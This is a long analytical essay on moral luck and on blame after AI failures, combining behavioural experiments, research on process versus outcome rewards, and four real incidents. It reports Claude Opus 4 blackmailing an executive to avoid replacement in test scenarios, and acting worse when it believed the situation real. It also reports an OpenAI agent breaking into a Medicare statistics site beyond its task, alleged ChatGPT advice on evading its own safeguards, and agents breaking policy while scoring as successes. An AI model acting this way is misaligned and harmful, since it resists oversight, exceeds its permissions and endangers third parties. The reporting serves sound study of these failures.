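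*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* supports this conclusion. In its experiments, people gave a human more of the blame for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even when there was no time to do so, as in a self-driving car crash. Having a manual mode may therefore be enough to bring about the kind of blame that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin called defamation.

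In Longin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people rated a driver who had crashed as less responsible if the AI assistant was active, by an average of 28 points on the 200-point scale. They did so even though most of them described the assistant as a tool. When another 194 people read about a warning system without AI, the researchers found no such sharing of responsibility between driver and system. So calling a device "AI" may be enough to make people hold its user less responsible, even if the device does no more than an ordinary warning light.

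### Excuses for oneself

In three studies with 1,259 people, Dong and Bocian (2023, *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*) found that participants used an AI's involvement as an excuse mainly for themselves and people like them.

In the clearest study, 587 people either imagined having $10 to share with a stranger or read about someone called Riley who had it. Before deciding, they or Riley asked an AI adviser called Delphi whether keeping $8 would be ethical. People who then imagined keeping the $8 rated their own conduct, and people who read about Riley rated Riley's, from −50 (worst) to 50 (best).

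| Delphi's advice about keeping $8 | Average rating of oneself | Average rating of Riley |
|---|---|---|
| It is ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| It is unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People were more lenient with themselves than with Riley when Delphi approved, and harder on themselves when it disapproved. They don't seem to have excused themselves all the time, but they did when the AI's advice gave them an excuse. A smaller study found weaker evidence of a similar difference between how people judged those of their own gender and those of the other gender.

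In another of the studies, people imagined that they or somebody else had chosen a driving style for a self-driving Tesla. The car hit a pedestrian in the "Assertive" style and stopped in time in the "Chill" style. After the accident, people judged themselves slightly more leniently than others (−32.6 compared with −36.0). They also considered the car more capable of thinking and sensing for itself when it was their own. The study isn't a test of luck, because the "Assertive" style was also the riskier choice, and people had a reason to judge that choice more harshly whatever happened.

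These experiments used imagined situations with nothing at stake, and real consequences might make the bias stronger. The people who know most about an AI accident are often those who built or used the system, and they have the most to gain from describing the system as autonomous. The founder who skipped the dosing test may sincerely believe that the model did something nobody could have expected. That belief is weak evidence of a responsibility gap, because the founder would find it comforting whether or not it was true.

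## Judging AI systems by their aims, their reasoning or their results

Many people are willing to blame a robot or an AI pilot, but this doesn't show that a machine can deserve blame. Porter and colleagues think it can't, because it can't choose to act otherwise. Other philosophers think there may be some point in blaming AI systems even if they don't deserve it.

### Reasons to blame a machine

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask what purposes blame serves and which of them it can still serve when its target is a machine. They focus on systems that represent the world, have goals and act on both, as they think many AI systems already do. Suppose a self-driving car puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of the safety of pedestrians. Blaming the car can't serve as retribution, because it won't suffer, and Altehenger and Menges see no value in retribution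 anyway. But people who condemn the car can still stand up for pedestrians, show one another what standards they hold and start a conversation about how cars should drive. The car doesn't have to understand any of this, and people condemn long-dead slaveholders for much the same reasons.

It normally seems unfair to blame someone who isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges reply that this is largely because blame hurts, and that it doesn't seem to hurt today's machines. They claim only that there is *some* reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. One reason against blaming them is that it may let their designers off too easily. This worry is realistic, since Meier and colleagues found that people who put more blame on a machine put less on the human involved. Pedestrians could also get most of the benefits of blaming the car by protesting against the company that sold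 it.

Their account implies, though they don't discuss it, that a car that has hit somebody through bad luck is no better a target for the pedestrians' protest than a car with the same software that hasn't. The pedestrians object to priorities that both cars share.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard starts from the ways people hold one another responsible and looks for versions that could work on machines. One is sanctions that change how a system behaves, though Tigard expects these to work less well on a system more intelligent than people. Tigard admits that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to human beings. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), a reply to the philosopher Marc Champagne, who thinks responsibility is an objective matter, Tigard adds that AI systems aren't similar enough to us to be candidates for the same sort of responsibility.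 So Tigard offers a way to treat machines as responsible for some purposes, but no reason to think they deserve resentment.

### Aims that somebody else chose

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that machines can't be responsible because their designers determine what they aim at. Suppose X secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that harm Z. Y may still be responsible for choosing one of them, because Y may have wanted to harm Z anyway. But if X plants beliefs and desires in Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of leaving Z alone, Y isn't responsible. Courtenage thinks a machine is always in Y's position in this second case.

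Companies have designers too, but their directors have wills of their own and can rewrite the company's aims. A machine might rewrite its own code, but it would follow standards that came from its original design. Courtenage also argues that randomness doesn't make a machine free. A person who rolls dice to decide what to do has chosen to rely on them, whereas a machine's designers made that choice for it.

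This comparison only partly fits a language model. A manipulator plants a desire on purpose, but OpenAI didn't mean to give GPT-5.1 its calculator habit. Courtenage allows that a machine with a very general design might have enough freedom to be responsible. But a habit that training produced by accident is no more the model's own choice than one somebody planted.

The model's aims are therefore a case of luck in character. When people reflect on their values, they too use a mind that other people helped to shape. So if not choosing its character excuses the model, the same may be true of the overconfident founder. This returns us to Nagel's problem that excusing people for what they don't control leaves almost nothing to blame them for. Courtenage could reply that parents leave a child much more freedom than designers leave a machine. That seems right, but it makes responsibility a matter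 of degree, and Courtenage admits that it is unclear where the line falls.

The argument is more useful for judging the designers. If they deliberately gave a system a harmful aim, they are to blame in the same way that X is to blame for manipulating Y. If the aim emerged by accident, the only question is the usual one of whether they took reasonable care.

### Correction without blame

Developers can correct a faulty system without settling whether it deserves blame. To decide whether to retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, they need only a good estimate of how it will behave. If two copies of a health assistant share a fault that makes them recommend dangerous doses of heart drugs, both need the same repair, even if users have asked only one of them about those drugs.

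*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that must verify callers' identities. A caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent changes the booking without checking who is calling. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results. But someone who guessed a booking reference could get a booking changed the same way, so the agent needs correcting just as much as if a fraudster had called.

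Possible results still matter. Suppose two agents that manage files each complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails harmlessly and the other sometimes fails in ways that could do permanent damage. The second agent needs correcting more urgently, even if it hasn't done any damage yet.

### Running the same decision again

A single result is usually a poor guide to how a system will behave. Suppose a well-tested assistant gives a dangerous answer to a difficult dosing question 2% of the time, and a badly tested one does so 6% of the time. An inspector who asks each of them once will get two safe answers about 92% of the time. If exactly one answer is dangerous, there is a 24% chance that it came from the well-tested assistant. The inspector would have to ask each assistant many times to see the difference clearly.

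| Times the inspector asks each assistant | Dangerous answers expected from the well-tested one | Dangerous answers expected from the badly tested one | Chance that the badly tested one does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 100 | 2 | 6 | About 10% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 60 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers can return a model to the same starting point many times and change only the random draw that picks its words, which nobody can do with a person. We can't send Nagel's driver back to the same morning a thousand times, with the same worn brakes and no memory of the earlier trips, and count how many children die. Researchers routinely rerun models, though on a small scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), for example, mostly reports a model's average score over four attempts.

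Repeated runs can also separate luck from ability. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 handle simulated customers of an online shop and attempt each task four times. It succeeded in 79% of attempts, completing 92% of the tasks at least once and 58% all four times. If every attempt had independently had a 79% chance of success, it would have completed about 99.8% of the tasks at least once and 39% all four times. So some tasks were reliably easy for GPT-5 and others reliably hard. On the 34% of tasks with mixed results, a single attempt could have made GPT-5 look better or worse than it was.

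Averaging over runs removes only chance variation between them, and doesn't show how the model would answer a question nobody thought to ask. A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 38 models a graduate economics exam five times and added misleading information to some of the questions. The models' accuracy fell, but their answers stayed consistent across runs.

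Investigators also need to rerun the same system, which may no longer be available. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on a test about spacecraft in March and 98.5% in April, under the same model name. Changes to the model, the prompt or the testing software can affect such scores. If a firm doesn't keep a copy of the version that gave the dangerous dose, investigators may be unable to find out whether it would have given that answer rarely or often.

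### Rewarding right answers or sound steps

Developers also choose between judging by results and judging by process when they train a model. They can reward it for reaching the right answer or for taking sound steps towards one. If they reward only right answers, they will sometimes reward faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on a model's reasoning steps with feedback on its final answers, using school maths problems. Both kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but feedback on steps led to fewer mistakes in the solutions that reached the right answer. The lowest share of these solutions containing a mistake was 12.4% for models trained directly on their final answers and 3.8% for methods that used feedback on steps. These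 figures are rough because the people checking the solutions often disagreed. The 12.4% would have been 2.1% if two checkers had to agree on a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Surprisingly, its scores matched people's judgments of the steps better than they matched whether the final answers were right. When the researchers used those scores as the reward, the share of correctly answered problems with mistakes in their steps fell to 5.5%. So a model can learn something about good process from results alone, given enough of them, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be true only of their set of problems.

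*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 solution steps as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers trained a model to predict those marks. The model scored many solutions to each new problem by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On questions from recent exams, the model's top choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scoring model trained on final answers.

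In these comparisons, judging the steps led to better results even by the standard of final answers. One reason is that marking each step shows where a mistake occurred, not just that there was one. Lightman and colleagues also point out that grading by answers gives full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. However, they tested only how well each method chose among finished solutions, and didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

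### Right answers for the wrong reasons

More recent research has measured how often models reach the right answer by luck or bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had maths graduate students check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for right answers. Of 117 right answers to competition problems, only 49.6% had sound reasoning. The students found flaws in the reasoning behind all 13 of the models' right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

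In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning into six types. In one type, a wrong method happens to work for the numbers in the question, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another, which they call a miracle step, the right answer appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. They suspect that the model has often memorised the answer. When they made a model answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely guesses included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of flaw.

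Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 problems that their own small model had solved only by bad reasoning. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems. The researchers then rewarded a model according to a marking guide for each problem, rather than only for its answer. Miracle steps, in which a model jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation, fell by 71%. The share of problems from a 2024 maths competition that the model could solve by sound reasoning within 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

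Newer models seem to do better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) checked 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to difficult physics questions. Of 154 right answers, 24 had a mistake somewhere in the reasoning, but the argument for the answer itself failed in only two. One of those two questions was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonant frequency. The model's argument was that the *amplitude* falls, and its answer, "down", was right only because the frequency falls as well.

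We can't compare this directly with the 49.6% that Guo and colleagues found, because the subjects and marking rules differed. For example, Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible claim as a mistake just because the model hadn't justified it. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also finds that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models.

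A right answer is decent evidence of good reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of AI models found about 14 times as many fatal flaws per solution when one model's answer was wrong as when it was right. But a developer who checks only answers won't look for flaws in the reasoning behind the right ones.

Agents show a similar pattern when they carry out tasks. Cao and colleagues found that between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes, depending on the model and the type of task, involved a violation such as breaking a policy or telling the customer something false. An AI judge identified the violations, so the figures depend on its accuracy. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke a required procedure in 48 of 58 runs despite a perfect score for the result. Some of these violations may be trivial, but a customer-service agent that skips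 confirmations will eventually cancel the wrong order.

### Checking the reasoning

Results also affect AI judges. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for mistakes in the physics solutions, with and without giving them the correct answer. Knowing the correct answer helped the models notice mistakes in solutions that reached a wrong answer, but there was no sign that it helped them find flawed reasoning behind a right one.

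The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of faulty solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had found the exact mistake with no answer to consult, it now passed the solution. This resembles the outcome effect in people. As Yeadon and colleagues point out, it isn't necessarily irrational, because a right answer is evidence of sound reasoning. But anyone who wants to assess the reasoning itself should have the judge give its verdict before it sees the answer.

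Rewarding steps also has problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit the quirks of whatever scores its steps, and so score well without reasoning any better. Labels for steps are also expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several alternatives to paying people for them. One is to continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This still judges the step by its results, but over enough attempts that one lucky ending matters much less. Another is to take the labels from a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. This works well for mathematics, but no such checker exists for judging whether a health assistant took enough care with a patient.

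### Attempts that can't hurt anyone

Researchers also test models in invented situations where a harmful choice has no victim. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models from several developers had access to the email of a made-up company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

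These runs are like Oxana's failed attempt to kill Eve, except that they could never have succeeded. If results don't affect blame, the lack of a victim doesn't excuse an attempt. Even if a model can't deserve blame, this matters a great deal for correcting it. A developer that ignored such a test because nobody got hurt would be ignoring the best evidence it was likely to get before the model hurt someone.

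However, an attempt requires an intention, and it isn't clear that the models had one. The researchers wrote the story, gave the models a goal and left them few good options. A model trained on a lot of fiction might produce blackmail because such stories usually lead to it. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter because, as Yeadon and colleagues note, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

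One reply is that a model's behavior can need correcting even if the model didn't intend harm. If a model sends a blackmail email because the story seemed to call for one, a real executive who received it would be no better off than if the model had meant harm. Another reply is that repeated runs can provide some evidence of an aim, because researchers can change one detail at a time. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail stopped. That result fits a system that blackmails as a means to an end, which is roughly what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention requires, but it also fits a system that has learned what threatened characters do in stories.

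Anthropic also compared runs according to what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. It also suggests that a model may behave better in tests than in real use.

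The tests are much weaker evidence about how often a model would do such things at work. The 96% applies to one carefully constructed story, in which the model learns both that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible has a secret. Few office assistants would learn both at once. To estimate how often the behaviour would happen, developers need tests closer to ordinary use, such as the replayed conversations that Williams and colleagues used. But once a developer has seen its own model do this in a test, it can't reasonably call a real case unforeseeable, even if it doesn't know how often such cases would happen.

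## How blame fell after real AI incidents and near misses

Investigators can't rerun a real incident the way researchers can rerun a model thousands of times, but they can reconstruct what people decided beforehand and sometimes tell how close things came to ending differently. Four cases, one from 2018 and three from 2026, allow a rough comparison. Two ended in deaths, one in a data breach whose direct effects the Australian prime minister called minor, and one in no injuries, according to the company involved.

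### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the US to prevent more of them, and doesn't assign blame.

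The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each switch discarded her earlier positions, so the software never predicted her path. By the time it detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds were left. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that could no longer prevent the crash.

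Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its braking switched on. The car avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber knew about several of these risks. Its operators sometimes encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect this. About five months before the crash, the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

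Five days before the fatal crash, manager Robbie Miller emailed executives that Uber's self-driving cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that operators seldom lost their jobs for repeated infractions, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Uber replied that its internal safety review had covered the information in the email and that the whole team was focused on returning to the road safely.

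The earlier accidents are weaker evidence against Uber than they seem. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode over the previous year and a half, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may also have counted damage to cars that people were driving. The warning about lax discipline is more relevant, because it concerned the kind of failure that preceded Herzberg's death.

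Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to cover about a third of a mile. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road, and nothing happened. The look that ended in Herzberg's death lasted about five seconds. The two lapses are very nearly those of Nagel's pair of drivers, except that the same person committed both on one night and the worse one did no harm.

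### The operator and the company

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that hadn't put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

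The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a short letter returning the case, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

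Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers also argued that Uber shared the blame because leaving her alone in the car made an accident "not a question of if but when".

Uber did face some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its tests eight days after the crash, and the company kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. It resumed testing with two operators in each car, Volvo's automatic braking switched on, and a system that alerts a supervisor when an operator looks away.

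If Herzberg had crossed a minute later, probably nothing would have happened to Vasquez. She had never received a reprimand, she had earned a performance reward a few months before, and investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings. If someone had, she would likely have been retrained or dismissed, judging by the company's records. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators on camera breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car.

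Those 18 operators are the closest match in the four cases to a group of lucky counterparts. They broke the same rule in the same job, and Uber at most dismissed them, while Vasquez got a criminal conviction. The comparison isn't exact, because some of them may only have glanced at a message, which is less serious than streaming a show for a whole trip.

Her lawyers' remark about "if" and "when" is also a good argument about luck. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. Suppose that, with so little supervision, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would kill someone that year would then be about 22%. A death was therefore much less a matter of luck for Uber than for Vasquez, yet she was the one who faced charges. One defense of this is that she knew she wasn't watching the road and her managers didn't. But they could easily have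 found out, and her carelessness doesn't excuse theirs. Polk's letter gave no reasons, so it doesn't show whether she thought Uber had done nothing criminal or only that nobody could prove it.

### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said that staff had reviewed the account after an automated system detected it, but hadn't told the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

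According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees reviewed the account, some wanted to call the police, and OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm highly critical of OpenAI, isn't a neutral source, but its version is compatible with OpenAI's. Staff could have disagreed about whether the account met the threshold, or agreed that it didn't and thought the threshold was too high.

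A shooting isn't enough to show that a company's threshold for reporting users to the police was careless. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content without reporting them, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to someone who goes on to kill. The chance that at least one of a year's banned users goes on to kill is then about 39%. Reporting all 5,000 might prevent a killing, but it would also send the police to thousands of people who were never going to hurt anyone. Whether the company should report them depends on the size of the risk, what the police could do about it and what a false report does to the person reported, and these stay the same even if one of the 5,000 commits a murder.

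OpenAI has since changed its position. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes a company representative as saying that it would report the same account if it found it today. A company may sensibly raise its standards after a disaster without having been negligent before it, so the change need not be an admission of fault, though critics could take it as one. Hindsight bias could also make the old messages look more alarming than they did in June 2025. If some employees did want to call the police at the time, that is better evidence against OpenAI, because they didn't know what would happen.

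The second account raises the separate question of whether the ban worked. Later allegations about what ChatGPT told the shooter come mainly from the journalist Mark Follman, whose *Mother Jones* article alleges that ChatGPT explained how to get around its own safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article doesn't describe its sources. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covers a further report, which alleges that the chatbot gave advice on assembling 3D-printed weapons accessories. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026) reports that Follman was still waiting for answers from OpenAI in late September.

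If these allegations are true, they describe a failure that is in one way more serious than the decision not to call the police, which was a judgment about one person under uncertainty. A chatbot that tells users how to get around its own safeguards is faulty no matter who is asking.

By September 2026, OpenAI faced several lawsuits over the shooting, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). Had the shooter changed their mind, there would have been no victims and no lawsuits, and people outside the company would probably never have heard of the account. OpenAI might also have kept its old threshold. Even if OpenAI was wrong not to call the police, it is unclear whether a call would have saved anyone, since that depends on what the police would have found and done.

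### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

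OpenAI told the government agency in charge of the site that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November.

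The outcome depended partly on luck. The agent got into a Medicare statistics site, but it might have found a similar weakness in a system full of patients' records. It could also write to the server, so it might have damaged something. OpenAI therefore can't take much credit for the mild result. But if the Medicare site had been as well protected as the institute's, both of the agent's attempts to obtain non-public data would have failed, and there would have been no breach for the prime minister to condemn. The same agent tried both sites within a short time while doing the same task, so the difference between a failed attempt and a national incident came from the websites' security.

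Luck had much less to do with the timing of OpenAI's warning. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of test and training runs. The size of that review may explain why OpenAI took almost two months to notice the incident, but not why it took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, or why it then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff didn't see the email for about a day and a half. Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

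That complaint is about answerability, because people are owed a prompt explanation when someone else's agent breaks into their systems, even if it takes little data and does little damage. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. If the agent had copied patients' records, the consequences for OpenAI would almost certainly have been much worse, even though OpenAI would have made the same decision to run the agent and been just as slow to report the breach.

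### Waymo's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis drove into a section of Route 101 near San Francisco that was closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On a different freeway, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

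Waymo said that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with officials to resume freeway service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had already led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California once earlier in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

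The company's reply is about results, but the DMV's case was about the risk from company cars that had repeatedly driven into construction zones despite corrective measures. It was luck whether anyone was standing in the closed lanes on a given night, and if the incursions had continued, a car would eventually have entered when someone was there. Three cars entering the same closure also looks more like a shared fault than three separate pieces of bad luck.

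Waymo's overall safety record is a better defence than the fact that nobody was hurt on one night. Fortune reported in November that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Luck can't explain much of the difference over that distance. But cars that are safe on average can still be dangerous in one situation, and the DMV let Waymo's cars stay on city streets, so its order fit the problem fairly well.

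If one of the cars had hit a construction worker, the DMV would probably have gone further, and prosecutors and the worker's family might have become involved. The pressure on Waymo might have been weaker if nobody had filmed the car trying to pass the police, although the DMV was already concerned about the construction zones. Even when a failure harms nobody, blame depends partly on whether someone happens to notice it.

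### Cases with deaths and cases without

| Case | Direct harm | Main fault, found or alleged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | One death | Distracted operator and poor supervision | Conviction of the operator, no charges against Uber, suspension of its tests |
| Tumbler Ridge | Eight people killed | Allegedly, failing to tell the police and giving dangerous advice | Lawsuits against OpenAI and criticism from politicians |
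| Medicare | Access to non-public files, but no sign of access to patients' records, according to OpenAI | Running an agent without the usual safeguards and reporting late | Public criticism, a taskforce and a review |
| Waymo | None, according to Waymo | Repeatedly entering construction zones | A freeway ban in California |

California restricted a company even though there was no victim. It acted six days after the three cars entered the closure, slightly faster than Arizona's governor acted after Herzberg's death. These restrictions are meant to prevent the next accident, so it makes sense that they depend on the risk.

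The criminal conviction and the lawsuits, however, followed deaths. This fits the experiments in which results affected people's views about punishment more than their views about wrongness. But a simpler explanation is that nobody can be charged with homicide unless somebody has died. The pattern might reflect what the law allows and be weak evidence of whom officials considered most blameworthy.

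The deaths also changed what the public learned. Journalists and investigators looked for earlier warnings and found Miller's email and the banned account. Before anyone was hurt, few people outside the companies had a reason to ask about either.

Fault was no easier to assign when someone had died. In Tempe, the person closest to the accident was convicted, much as participants in the hospital experiment held a nurse responsible simply for being involved. In Tumbler Ridge, a killer's deliberate choice came between OpenAI's decision and the deaths. The fault is clearer in the Medicare case, where OpenAI sent its email a month after it recorded the breach.

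### Why four cases can't settle the question

The claims about what would have happened to Vasquez, OpenAI or Waymo if the outcome had been different are guesses based on how people treated similar failures. Volvo could simulate how its brakes would have responded to Herzberg, but there is no comparable test of how a prosecutor would have responded to a near miss. The guess about Vasquez is the best supported, because Uber kept records of other operators who broke the same rule.

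Harmless failures also seldom get a proper investigation. According to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*, Miller complained in his email that Uber took two weeks to look into a near collision, and that managers "essentially ignored" a car that had swerved onto a sidewalk until he raised it again days later. If investigators study mainly disasters, they can't tell how often the same mistakes happen without causing harm.

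Suppose there are 1,000 test programmes, and managers at 200 of them ignore a serious warning. Those programmes have a 2% chance of killing someone, and the other 800 have a 0.5% chance. On average, each group will have four programmes with a fatal accident. Investigators who look only at those eight will find an ignored warning in half of them. They can't tell from this that ignoring a warning makes a death four times as likely, because half of all programmes might ignore warnings. They also won't hear about the 196 programmes that ignored a warning and killed nobody. Similarly, to judge how much the reported disagreement at OpenAI should count against it, we would need to know how often its staff want to call the police about an account and nothing happens.

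Finally, the cases differ in more than luck. One involves an employee who broke a rule, another involves a stranger who committed murder, and the other two involve machines that went where they shouldn't have. They took place in three countries, and the first happened eight years before the rest. The public may have lost patience with AI companies in that time, which could explain a quick response to Waymo just as well as a new willingness to judge by risk. Comparisons within one organisation avoid most of these problems. Comparing Uber's 18 operators with each other reveals more about luck than comparing Uber with Waymo, and it would reveal still more if Uber had recorded how long each operator looked away.

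## What laws make AI companies answer for

In the four incidents, criminal charges and lawsuits followed deaths, while California could restrict Waymo before its cars had hurt anyone. This is partly because laws apply under different conditions. Some require a guilty mind, some require that careless conduct caused harm, and some require that a defective product did. Others require only that a company breach a duty, even if nobody gets hurt. The table applies these laws to the two firms that skipped the dosing test and to the careful firm whose assistant hurt a user anyway.

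| Trigger | Careless, and a user is hurt | Careless, and nobody is hurt | Careful, and a user is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty mind | Possible charges if managers knew of the danger | Possible charges, but only for offences that need no injury | No charges |
| Careless conduct that causes harm | Probably pays | Nobody can sue | Doesn't pay |
| Defective product that causes harm | Probably pays | Nobody can sue | May well pay |
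| Breached duty, with no harm needed | Penalty, if a law required the test | Same penalty | No penalty |

### Guilty minds and a penal lottery

Neither firm meant to hurt anyone, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue that managers were reckless in releasing an untested assistant they knew might recommend dangerous doses. Many offences also require a particular result. Manslaughter, for example, requires a death, and the unlucky firm's patient survived. Endangerment requires only that someone put others at serious risk, so in principle managers at both firms could face charges. The backup driver in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment, although prosecutors took up her case only because somebody had died.

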